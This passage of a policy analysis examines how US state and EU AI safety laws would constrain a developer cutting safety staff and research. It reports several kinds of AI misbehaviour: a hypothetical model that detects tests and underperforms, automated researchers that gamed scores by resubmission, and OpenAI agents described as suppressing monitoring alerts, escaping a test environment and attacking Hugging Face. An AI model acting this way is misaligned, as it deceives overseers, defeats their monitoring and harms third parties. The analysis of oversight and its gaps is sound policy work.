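Closing a research group is also not a violation in itself. An employee who reported that a developer had closed its interpretability team would have to connect the closure to a broken promise or to a specific and substantial danger.

### What New York changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers the same ten subjects as SB 53 and has the same 30-day rule for changes, but differs in a few places relevant to a downturn.

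New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives officials a better basis for objecting to a vague one. The developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, so it needs people who can establish the facts quickly. It can request a slower schedule for its internal-use summaries, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has to agree.

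That office can also write rules, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps require developers to report how many people work on safety, which would make cuts visible. Requiring a minimum headcount would go much further, and the clause on further requirements mentions only reporting and publication. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

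Large developers fund the office in proportional shares, so a fall in New York's tax revenue should not by itself leave it short of money. But the charge pays for supervision, and a developer in financial trouble must pay it on top of its own safety budget.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on other law.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as a third use of the template behind the California and New York laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), say the main difference is that Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, while the other two states do not. The House passed the bill 110 to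 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment after the Senate's version.

That version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the framework and audit duties, which begin a year later. The later start for frameworks matters little to a large developer that already needs one in California. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as New York, and also charges large developers for the cost of supervision. Its whistleblower rules use California's definition of a covered employee, but a change to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act forbids retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. An interpretability researcher would therefore have clearer protection in Illinois than under SB 53's own rules.

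The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks and public reports, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor's report must give:

- a finding on whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
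- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation;
- the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary.

An audit of this kind cannot stop a developer from weakening its framework. If the developer changes the framework to promise "suitable methods" instead of six specialists, and follows the 30-day rule, the auditor should find that it complied. The recommendations also concern compliance, so the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised tests are good enough.

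The audit is more useful against a developer that cuts the work and leaves the promise in place. This is a tempting way to save money because it avoids a public retreat and outsiders can rarely detect it, but an auditor who reads the test records can. If the chance of detection rises from one in ten to eight in ten, the expected sanction for breaking the promise becomes eight times as large. The developer then has to fund the work or withdraw the promise publicly. Yearly reports would also help outsiders track a series of retreats that each looked minor.

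Of all the provisions in the three laws, the clause on "empowerment" comes closest to addressing resources. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a head of safety with no staff and no say over releases has not been empowered. But the act does not define the word, and the clause concerns senior personnel, so a developer might still comply if it kept a powerful head of safety while shrinking the team.

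Much depends on the auditor, which the developer chooses and pays. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result, but the audit clause doesn't prevent a developer from hiring a more agreeable firm the next year. Auditors also need experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, who are expensive.

The news report *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives one indication of the cost of outside scrutiny. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models took part. OpenAI provided the access free, and METR relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A compliance audit could cost much less or much more than this investigation of one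 incident. The case also shows that an outside investigator may depend heavily on the company it is investigating, which could become awkward if that company needed to save money.

### Rules for auditors in California

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate the people who check AI systems. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Illinois's first audits will come a year before the registry has to open.

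SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must act on selecting and regulating these organizations by 1 January 2028, and each organization must report yearly to the agency and the legislature. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists Senator Jerry McNerney as the bill's author, and his office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

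The summaries of both laws list duties for the agency and the assessors, but no requirement that developers commission an assessment. An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a reason to pay for one. In injury lawsuits, a developer with a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. The summary of the final version includes no such reward. The two laws may make audits more trustworthy, but a developer could still skip a voluntary one to save money.

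| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Reference to safety staff or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027, "in detail" | From January 2028 | None |
| Review the framework yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | With the framework, from January 2028 | None |
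| Publish risk summaries at release | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, in machine-readable form | None |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, with state agreement to updates | None |
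| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | None |
| Make no materially false statements about risk | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | None |
| Protect whistleblowers | Covered employees | No section in the act | Covered employees, and any employee under the general Whistleblower Act | Protects employees against retaliation, but sets no staffing level |
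| Commission a yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 | Auditor assesses the "empowerment" of senior personnel |
| Pay towards supervision | No | Proportional share | Proportional share | Money for the regulator only |

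## Which safety research does no law require?

The EU and state laws require developers to test their models, protect them and report on them. Developers can often do this with existing methods, so a duty to test doesn't necessarily require research. The rules come close to requiring some kinds of safety research, offer others as one option among several, and omit a few.

SB 53 contains little about safety research. In the text archived by AGORA, the legislature assumes in its opening findings that companies research the effects of their technology. None of the ten subjects in a safety framework is a research programme, and New York uses the same ten. A developer could promise research in its framework, and that promise would be enforceable until the developer withdrew it. The EU's Code is detailed enough to sort safety research by whether the Code requires it.

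### Six kinds of research

| Research | What it tries to achieve | Position in the Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation science | Tests that measure dangerous abilities accurately | Required in practice | Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3: rigorous tests, at least state of the art |
| Robustness of safeguards | Refusals and filters that withstand attack | Required in practice | Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 |
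| Study of deceptive tendencies | An understanding of when and why models mislead the people overseeing them | Countering deception in tests: required. Wider study: an example | Appendix 3.2; "model organisms" among the examples in Measure 3.2 |
| Interpretability | Explanations of a model's behaviour from its internal computations | An example, and only in part | Transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, among the examples in Measure 5.1 |
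| Supervision of more capable models | Ways to train and oversee a model whose work people cannot check | Not mentioned | No clause |
| Alignment theory | A precise account of goals and agency that developers could design from | Not mentioned | No clause |

No clause orders a developer to invent a test or a safeguard, but Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to give accurate results in the test setting, predict behaviour outside it and be reproducible. A test that met these requirements for last year's model may be too easy for this year's, so somebody has to keep redesigning it. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to check whether attackers can get round their safeguards. If attackers can, and the risk is then unacceptable, the developer has to improve the safeguards before proceeding.

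A developer must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, but does not have to find out why models become deceptive. Researchers can study that with a "model organism", a model they train to have a flaw, much as biologists study a disease in mice. For example, models that researchers had trained to deceive generally stayed deceptive after safety training, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Samwald and colleagues mention model organisms only in a list of example evaluation methods, alongside question sets and simulations, and a developer can choose other methods from the list.

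The word "interpretability" does not appear in the Code. The closest it comes is Measure 5.1, which lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety mitigation. Most interpretability research studies a model's internal computations, which its written reasoning may not reflect accurately. Evaluators can get access to a model's internal activations, but no clause requires anyone to study them.

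Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings lose their value once people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Research on supervising more capable models addresses this problem. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning and a person makes the final decision. The Code has no clause on such methods. Its examples of mitigations also include defences against a model that subverts other safeguards, and SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it manages the risk of a model getting round oversight. A developer could address both with monitoring and restricted access, without learning how to train a model whose work it cannot check.

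Alignment theorists try to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely, hoping that developers could then design systems that behave predictably in situations nobody has tested. Delaney and colleagues judged that foundational research of this kind is "not amenable to being mandated by regulation". The Code comes closest to requiring it where it mentions techniques that give high-assurance guarantees about a model's behaviour, which successful theory might produce. But the Code lists these techniques, too, only as an example of a mitigation.

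Recital (f), which covers research in general, states that the Code "should encourage" developers to advance the state of the art in safety and security. Encouragement carries no sanction, so S is zero in the condition V + S > C. Measure 3.5 lists support for independent scientific study of a model as an example of a monitoring method that signatories must take into account but need not adopt.

### Could the Code create demand for research anyway?

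Sorting research by clause may understate the Code's influence, because a developer might need research to meet a duty that never mentions it.

Loss of control is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. Appendix 1.4 defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, misalignment and power-seeking among the possible causes. Under Measure 7.2, a developer must justify proceeding and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that cannot tell whether its model is deceptive will struggle to write this description honestly. Research that answered that question could allow a release to go ahead, so it would have commercial value even though no clause requires it.

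Progress elsewhere puts some pressure on developers to keep up with safety research. Under Measure 7.6, a material improvement in evaluation methods can be a reason for a signatory to reassess a model that is already on sale. If a developer ignored the research, its earlier justification for the model might therefore no longer be valid.

Before the Code existed, Delaney and colleagues expected evaluation requirements to have this kind of effect. They thought companies would develop evaluation methods to satisfy regulators, and might prefer to do it themselves to shape the tests. But they expected the law to discourage research on model organisms. A company that demonstrated a dangerous flaw in the laboratory could prompt new regulation, and a court might be more likely to find it negligent if its products later failed.

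### A model that recognises a test

A hypothetical case shows the extent of the indirect demand. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 tasks relevant to building a biological weapon. The developer's framework requires it to add safeguards if the model's score plus a safety margin reaches 60. The model scores 40, but in a third of the runs its written reasoning includes a remark that the task looks like a test.

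The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming in it. The developer must minimise that risk, so it cannot simply report a score of 40. It makes the tasks more realistic and fine-tunes the model to do its best on similar ones, and the score rises to 52.

Nobody knows how much of the model's ability the tests are still missing. A safety margin of 5 brings the total to 57, which allows the developer to release the model with its existing safeguards, but a margin of 10 brings it to 62, which does not. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to account for the possibility that testers have not drawn out the model's full ability, so the right margin depends on how well the developer can detect when a model is performing below its ability in tests.

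Interpretability might help if researchers could find an internal signal that the model has recognised a test. Model organisms might help too. The developer could train a model to underperform on purpose and see whether its detector catches the underperformance. A reliable detector could justify the smaller margin and save the developer months of delay, so in this case there is indirect demand for research.

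But the developer has cheaper ways to comply. It could accept the margin of 10 and add the safeguards, or restrict the release to vetted customers if that made the risk acceptable. It could also argue for a margin of 5 and hope the AI Office agrees. Even a perfect detector would not show why the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or how to train a model that doesn't. Those are questions for long-horizon research, and the developer can release this model without answering them.

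In California, better detection of deception could even be unwelcome to developers, because it could give them more incidents to report. Serious deception by a model can be a reportable incident unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it, and a biology test arguably does not fall under that exception.

### Why the demand could fail when money is short

Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, but they can use ones that others developed. The Code's recitals recommend sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure because it saves effort. Sharing also weakens each developer's incentive to fund new methods. Suppose a better way to detect underperformance would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $20 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. They could split the cost, though each would do better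 if the other four paid. A rich developer might fund the work anyway for its reputation. One short of cash would probably wait for a university to publish a method.

Developers can realistically wait for outsiders' safety research, because outsiders produce a lot of it. In a forum discussion of the 2024 mapping *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, one commenter judged that outside research looked competitive with the leading developers' own and had probably contributed more to safety in total. This is one person's opinion, and a general downturn could also reduce outsiders' funding.

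If every developer waited, the state of the art would stop advancing. Developers would still have to show that the risk is acceptable, since that duty does not depend on what rivals do. Testing a more capable model with old methods leaves more doubt, which should mean a larger safety margin. But a weak justification would be easier to defend, because an official who wanted to reject a margin of 5 would have no better method to point to, and the developer could say it had used the best methods available.

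A three-year research programme may also finish too late to help with the justification the developer needs at its next release. A developer that might run out of cash will put little value on results that arrive after that.

The indirect demand is therefore strongest for evaluation science, robust safeguards and the detection of deception, which the Code already largely requires. It gives some support to interpretability, at least where a tool could soon help with an assessment. It probably gives very little support to alignment theory, or to debate and other ways to supervise more capable models.

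### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro (2026) counted safety papers in *Whose Safety?* to show how rarely such papers deal with racial harm, and their figures also show the field's recent priorities. They used one language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, and another to examine the candidates and assign each a main subject. They found 2,182 safety papers, and the annual number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

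The table combines some of Silva and Oduro's categories and adds a rough match to the Code.

| Main subject | Papers | Share | Position in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 35% | Example, in part |
| Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards | 673 | 31% | Required in practice |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18% | Fine-tuning for safety is an example of a mitigation |
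| Supervision of more capable models ("scalable oversight") | 113 | 5% | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations of harm and dangerous capabilities | 102 | 5% | Required in practice |
| Agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory | 37 | 2% | Not mentioned |
| Deception, model organisms and control of untrusted models | 19 | 1% | Partly required, partly examples |
| Other | 79 | 4% | Varies |

No law requires research on interpretability, scalable oversight or agent foundations, which together make up the largest group of published safety papers, at about 42 per cent. Safeguards and evaluations make up about 36 per cent.

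These figures cover the whole field, including universities, so a developer's own mix could be quite different. The count also misses work that developers publish elsewhere. Only 11 papers were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations, but developers often describe such tests in the reports that accompany a release. The labels are also uncertain. A second language model's decisions about which papers to keep at the screening stage almost always matched the original ones, but agreement was only moderate on whether safety was a main motive of a paper or a side note (a score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

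*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares corporate and academic papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability was the subject of 255 of the 1,272 corporate papers (20 per cent) and 438 of the 3,140 academic ones (14 per cent). The corporate safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. All of these papers appeared before the EU duties began to apply in August 2025, so companies apparently chose to concentrate on testing before any of these laws required it, perhaps because it helped them sell their products.

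The 2024 mapping is older but more detailed. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Research on making better use of human feedback accounted for 39 per cent of the papers, interpretability for 24, robustness for 13 and safety evaluations for 11. Work on human feedback also makes models more useful to customers, which helps to explain its lead. Within this area, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques that were ready to use over speculative ones such as debate. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, so at that time the survival of interpretability research at the leading developers depended heavily on Anthropic's budget and priorities.

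None of these counts measures staff, money or computing power. A developer may also keep its results secret, particularly on robustness, where a paper could help attackers. If the number of papers fell in a downturn, outsiders could not be sure whether the developer had cut the research or just stopped publishing it.

### Could AI systems do the research cheaply?

Safety research might survive without a mandate if it became cheap enough, because a large fall in C could make up for a fall in V. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the best evidence on this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic, and their automated researchers ran on an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8.

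The automated researchers had ten known failures to fix in small, openly available models. These included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a literature survey and the others' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score before trying again.

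For each benchmark (a standard test), the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, scored 0.5 because it closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method leaves any one of them unimproved. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

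For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

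An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150 an hour. At those rates, running five automated researchers for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus training the models, while one person's eight-hour day would cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the automated figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The reported results include none of these attempts.

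A smaller trial more closely resembled a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the same ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

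These results suggest that a developer could afford to keep fixing known failures even after deep cuts. But the method works only when the automated researchers can measure their success with a benchmark or an automated audit. That favours work on jailbreaks and sycophancy. Customers notice these failures, and work on them is close to what the Code requires. Chen and colleagues contrast this work with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. They also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

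*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about using automated researchers where no such score exists. Even if the AI systems were not trying to sabotage the work, their research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems noticed. A developer could then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. Guarding against this would require experts who can judge the research, and they cost more than the automated researchers' $4 an hour. A developer looking for savings might lay off these experts because the automated researchers seemed to be doing their job.

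## How far could a developer cut and still comply?

A developer that has to save money can lay off the researchers whose work no law requires, or it can do its required work with fewer people. A hypothetical example shows how much those researchers' jobs depend on whether the second option is possible.

Suppose a developer employs 300 safety staff. Of these, 230 do legally required work, such as testing models before release, protecting the weights and reporting incidents. The other 70 do research that no law requires. Revenue falls, and the company decides to cut 75 safety posts.

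If management makes no cuts to required work, it can dismiss all 70 researchers and still have five posts to cut. If it can do the required work with 10 per cent fewer people, it saves 23 posts there and cuts 52 of the 70 researchers, about 74 per cent. Each percentage point cut from required work staff could spare 2.3 research posts.

| Cut to required work | Required posts lost | Research posts lost | Share of research lost |
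|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70, with 5 cuts still to find | 100% |
| 10% | 23 | 52 | 74% |
| 20% | 46 | 29 | 41% |
| About 33% | 75 | 0 | 0% |

The table assumes that management wants to keep its researchers, but no law requires it to keep them. The developer could cut required work by 23 posts, dismiss all 70 researchers, and spend the 18 extra salaries on its next model. Room to cut required work therefore helps research only at a company that already values research, and elsewhere it reduces both required safety work and research.

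### Lawful ways to shrink required work

A developer can most easily cut safety work and still comply in California, where it can rewrite its safety framework without anyone's approval. Under the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, the developer also decides when an update makes a model "substantially modified" and therefore requires a new public report. Suppose a developer's framework counts any update that raises test scores by 5 per cent. It could change the figure to 15 per cent, publish the change with a justification, and report less often.

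The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives signatories less freedom, because an updated framework must still be at least state of the art. But a signatory can choose when to run the lighter tests that the Code requires during development, provided it can justify the choice. If the computing power used in a training run grows sixteenfold, testing at each doubling means four rounds of tests, while testing at each quadrupling means two.

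A signatory can also narrow its assessments. It must always assess the Code's four specified risks and follow a structured process to look for others, such as harm to public mental health or to democratic processes. If it concludes that its model poses none of these other systemic risks, it doesn't have to analyse them further. It can gather background information through a literature review instead of convening a panel of experts. It can stop paying outsiders to report flaws, because the Code lists this only as an example of monitoring, and it can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

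Automation could let a developer cut more posts than any of these. The lighter tests can run without people, and the Code's recitals favour efficient methods that are at least as safe. But the remaining staff may not notice when the automated checks fail. In the lawsuit described below, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that AI agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A developer that had replaced its monitoring staff with software would struggle to detect this.

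Finally, a developer can retire old models. The duty to monitor a model ends when the developer takes it off the market, and the duty to guard its weights ends when the developer securely deletes them. Retiring a model with few remaining customers could save money and reduce risk. Publishing the weights would also end the security duty, but the developer would first have to judge the risks of publication acceptable.

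### Relief for weaker models and smaller firms

A developer short of money might release smaller, cheaper models, and the Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. Appendix 2 explains how the two are compared.

The developer starts by choosing a reference model that it knows well and has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptably risky. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

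- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. If a small programming model were no better than its reference at biology but much better at cyberattacks, the developer would get relief only for the biological risk. For any risk that qualifies, the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If every identified risk qualifies, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It still has to assess the model before release, so the route mainly saves work that involves outsiders. Using this route would reduce outside scrutiny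 while the developer's own safety team was also shrinking.

The security exemption could save much more. Commitment 6, which covers theft of a model's weights, does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But other companies' progress can trigger the exemption. Suppose a developer freezes its best model for 18 months to save money, and meanwhile a rival publishes the weights of a better one. The Code would then no longer require the developer to protect its model's weights from theft, and a security team of 50 people could become optional. (The Code does not say how to compare a model that is worse overall but better at cyberattacks.) The developer would still have commercial reasons to guard its model, and would still have to keep any security promises in its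 California framework.

Smaller firms get modest relief. They can put less detail in their model reports, make one board member responsible for overseeing risk rather than the committee a larger company would need, and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. This would not help the developer in the example, whose safety staff alone exceeds the 250-employee limit in the EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The Code extends the relief to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps, but few developers of the most capable models are likely to be that small, even after heavy layoffs.

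### What happens when releases slow down

A developer can also reduce required work by releasing fewer models. Suppose that 90 of the 230 people in the example test new models and write the reports on them, work that each release triggers. The other 140 do standing work, such as security, misuse monitoring and incident response. If the company halved its number of releases, it might be able to cut only 30 of the 90, because the rest would still have to maintain the tests and run the lighter checks. Reducing the standing work by a tenth would remove another 14 posts. With these 44 posts cut, the research group would lose 31 people, about 44 per cent, and the developer could still comply with every law.

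But a struggling company may find it hard to avoid the rules triggered by a release, because it will probably keep improving its existing model to retain customers. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, further training, access to new tools or more computing power per answer can each require a new assessment if they materially change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the assessment before customers get the new version.

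Events elsewhere, such as a serious incident involving a similar model at another company, can also be grounds for updating a report. So a signatory cannot plan on a year without evaluation work, even if it releases nothing.

SB 53 has no equivalent trigger. A California developer that released nothing new for a year would not have to publish a new summary of its risk assessments. Its standing duties would continue, but any summaries of internal-use risk that it sent the state would be exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders would therefore learn less about a developer's safety work in the months when cuts to that work were most likely.

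The cuts would also be hard to reverse. When releases resumed, the Code's requirement for qualified evaluation teams with adequate time and staff would apply in full. A developer that had dismissed 30 evaluators would have to replace them, hire contractors or delay the release. A developer that expected a short slump might keep its evaluators for that reason alone.

### Could a developer leave the law's scope?

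In theory, a developer could escape California's requirements by falling below the law's thresholds. But it would remain a frontier developer even if it stopped training large models, because SB 53 defines the term as a developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the computing threshold.

The $500 million revenue test, by contrast, starts afresh each year. If a company's revenue fell from $800 million in 2027 to $450 million in 2028, it would owe the full duties throughout 2028, and those duties would end on 1 January 2029. If its revenue then recovered to $700 million in 2030, the full duties would return only in 2031.

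A developer with revenue of $10 billion would have to lose 95 per cent of it to fall outside the law this way, so this matters mainly for smaller developers. Moving the model into a subsidiary would not help, because the law also counts the revenue of anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same owner. For the same reason, a struggling developer with a rich parent company would still be covered.

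A company that falls below the revenue threshold is no longer required to have a safety framework. As a frontier developer, it must still report critical incidents, publish basic facts about new models and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the smaller company could not be fined under that clause for ignoring these duties, although the state might be able to use other laws.

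Bankruptcy could create another gap. If a bankrupt developer sold its model to an investor that had never trained one, the buyer would arguably not count as a frontier developer, at least until it began modifying the model. Legislators may revisit these definitions, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them.

The EU's rules apply regardless of a developer's revenue. A developer can escape them by withdrawing its models from the EU market, but it would lose its sales there just when it needed the money.

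### The price of a breach

A developer could also break the law and hope not to be caught. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose the 75 posts in the example cost $400,000 each per year, including computing power and overheads. Cutting them saves $30 million. If the developer takes all 75 from required work that it cannot lawfully reduce, and considers only the fine, the cut pays when

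saving > chance of the fine × size of the fine

A developer with turnover of $10 billion faces a maximum fine of $300 million, so the cut saves money on average if the chance of that fine is below 10 per cent. With turnover of $4 billion, the maximum fine is $120 million, and the cut saves money on average if the chance is below 25 per cent.

| Annual turnover | Maximum EU fine | Chance needed to deter, at the maximum fine | Chance needed to deter, at a third of the maximum |
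|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 million | Above 10% | Above 30% |
| $4 billion | $120 million | Above 25% | Above 75% |
| $1 billion | $30 million | Not even certainty is enough | Not even certainty is enough |

The fine deters less as revenue falls because it shrinks with revenue, while the cost of testing and protecting a given model stays much the same. If the developer's safety costs fell in proportion to its revenue, the chance of a fine needed to deter it would stay at 10 per cent.

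The last column is probably more realistic, since regulators seldom start with the maximum penalty. The threat is also weaker because the saving recurs every year until somebody discovers the breach. A developer with $10 billion of turnover that expected two undetected years would save $60 million, and the chance of a penalty needed to deter it would double to 20 per cent. The risk of bankruptcy weakens the threat too. If the company had an 80 per cent chance of surviving to pay, the original 10 per cent would rise to 12.5 per cent.

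The maximum fine depends on the developer's turnover in the year before the fine, so it can fall during an investigation. If a case opened when turnover was $10 billion and ended after a bad year, the maximum could be $120 million.

California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far smaller. Even if the state were certain to win, it would take 30 violations at the full amount to cancel a saving of $30 million. The statute does not specify how to count violations. If a developer skipped promised tests for four risks on each of three models, a court might find one violation, three or 12, and the penalty for 12 would be at most $12 million.

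### Costs beyond the fine

These calculations leave out the more serious threats. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer with $10 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU, three months without those sales would cost it $500 million in revenue. A 6 per cent chance of that loss would offset the $30 million saving, before counting any fine.

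A developer that gets caught will probably also have to restore the work it cut. That would end the savings, and the developer could face further sanctions if it delayed. Investors and large customers may react badly to an official finding that the company broke its safety promises. This could hurt most in a downturn, when the developer needs new funding.

Private claims can cost more than public penalties. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but people who are harmed can sue under other laws. OpenAI already faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. In November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google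 and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to a Russian trade-press report, Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

Most of these costs arise only after something has visibly gone wrong. They give a developer a strong reason to keep the staff who prevent harm from its current product, but much less reason to keep an evaluator whose tests usually find nothing alarming, or to write reports that few people read. They do almost nothing to protect long-term research, because any harm from cutting it may be years away and impossible to trace back.

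### Enforcement up to November 2026

Uuk's newsletter reported that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, which seems to be the start of enforcement in the EU. Such questions put some pressure on a developer to keep staff who can answer them, but they are much less severe than a 3 per cent fine.

American states moved faster, in response to an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), 15 state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a letter by early August telling it to preserve its records of the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and issued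 a subpoena in September, then sued the company on 16 November.

Several of California Attorney General Bonta's allegations bear on understaffed safety work. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The company also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

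OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, the Associated Press reported. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute. It does not cite SB 53, although a claim under the unfair competition law can be based on a breach of another statute. Perhaps the complaint relies on older laws because SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident may not cover an escape that injures nobody.

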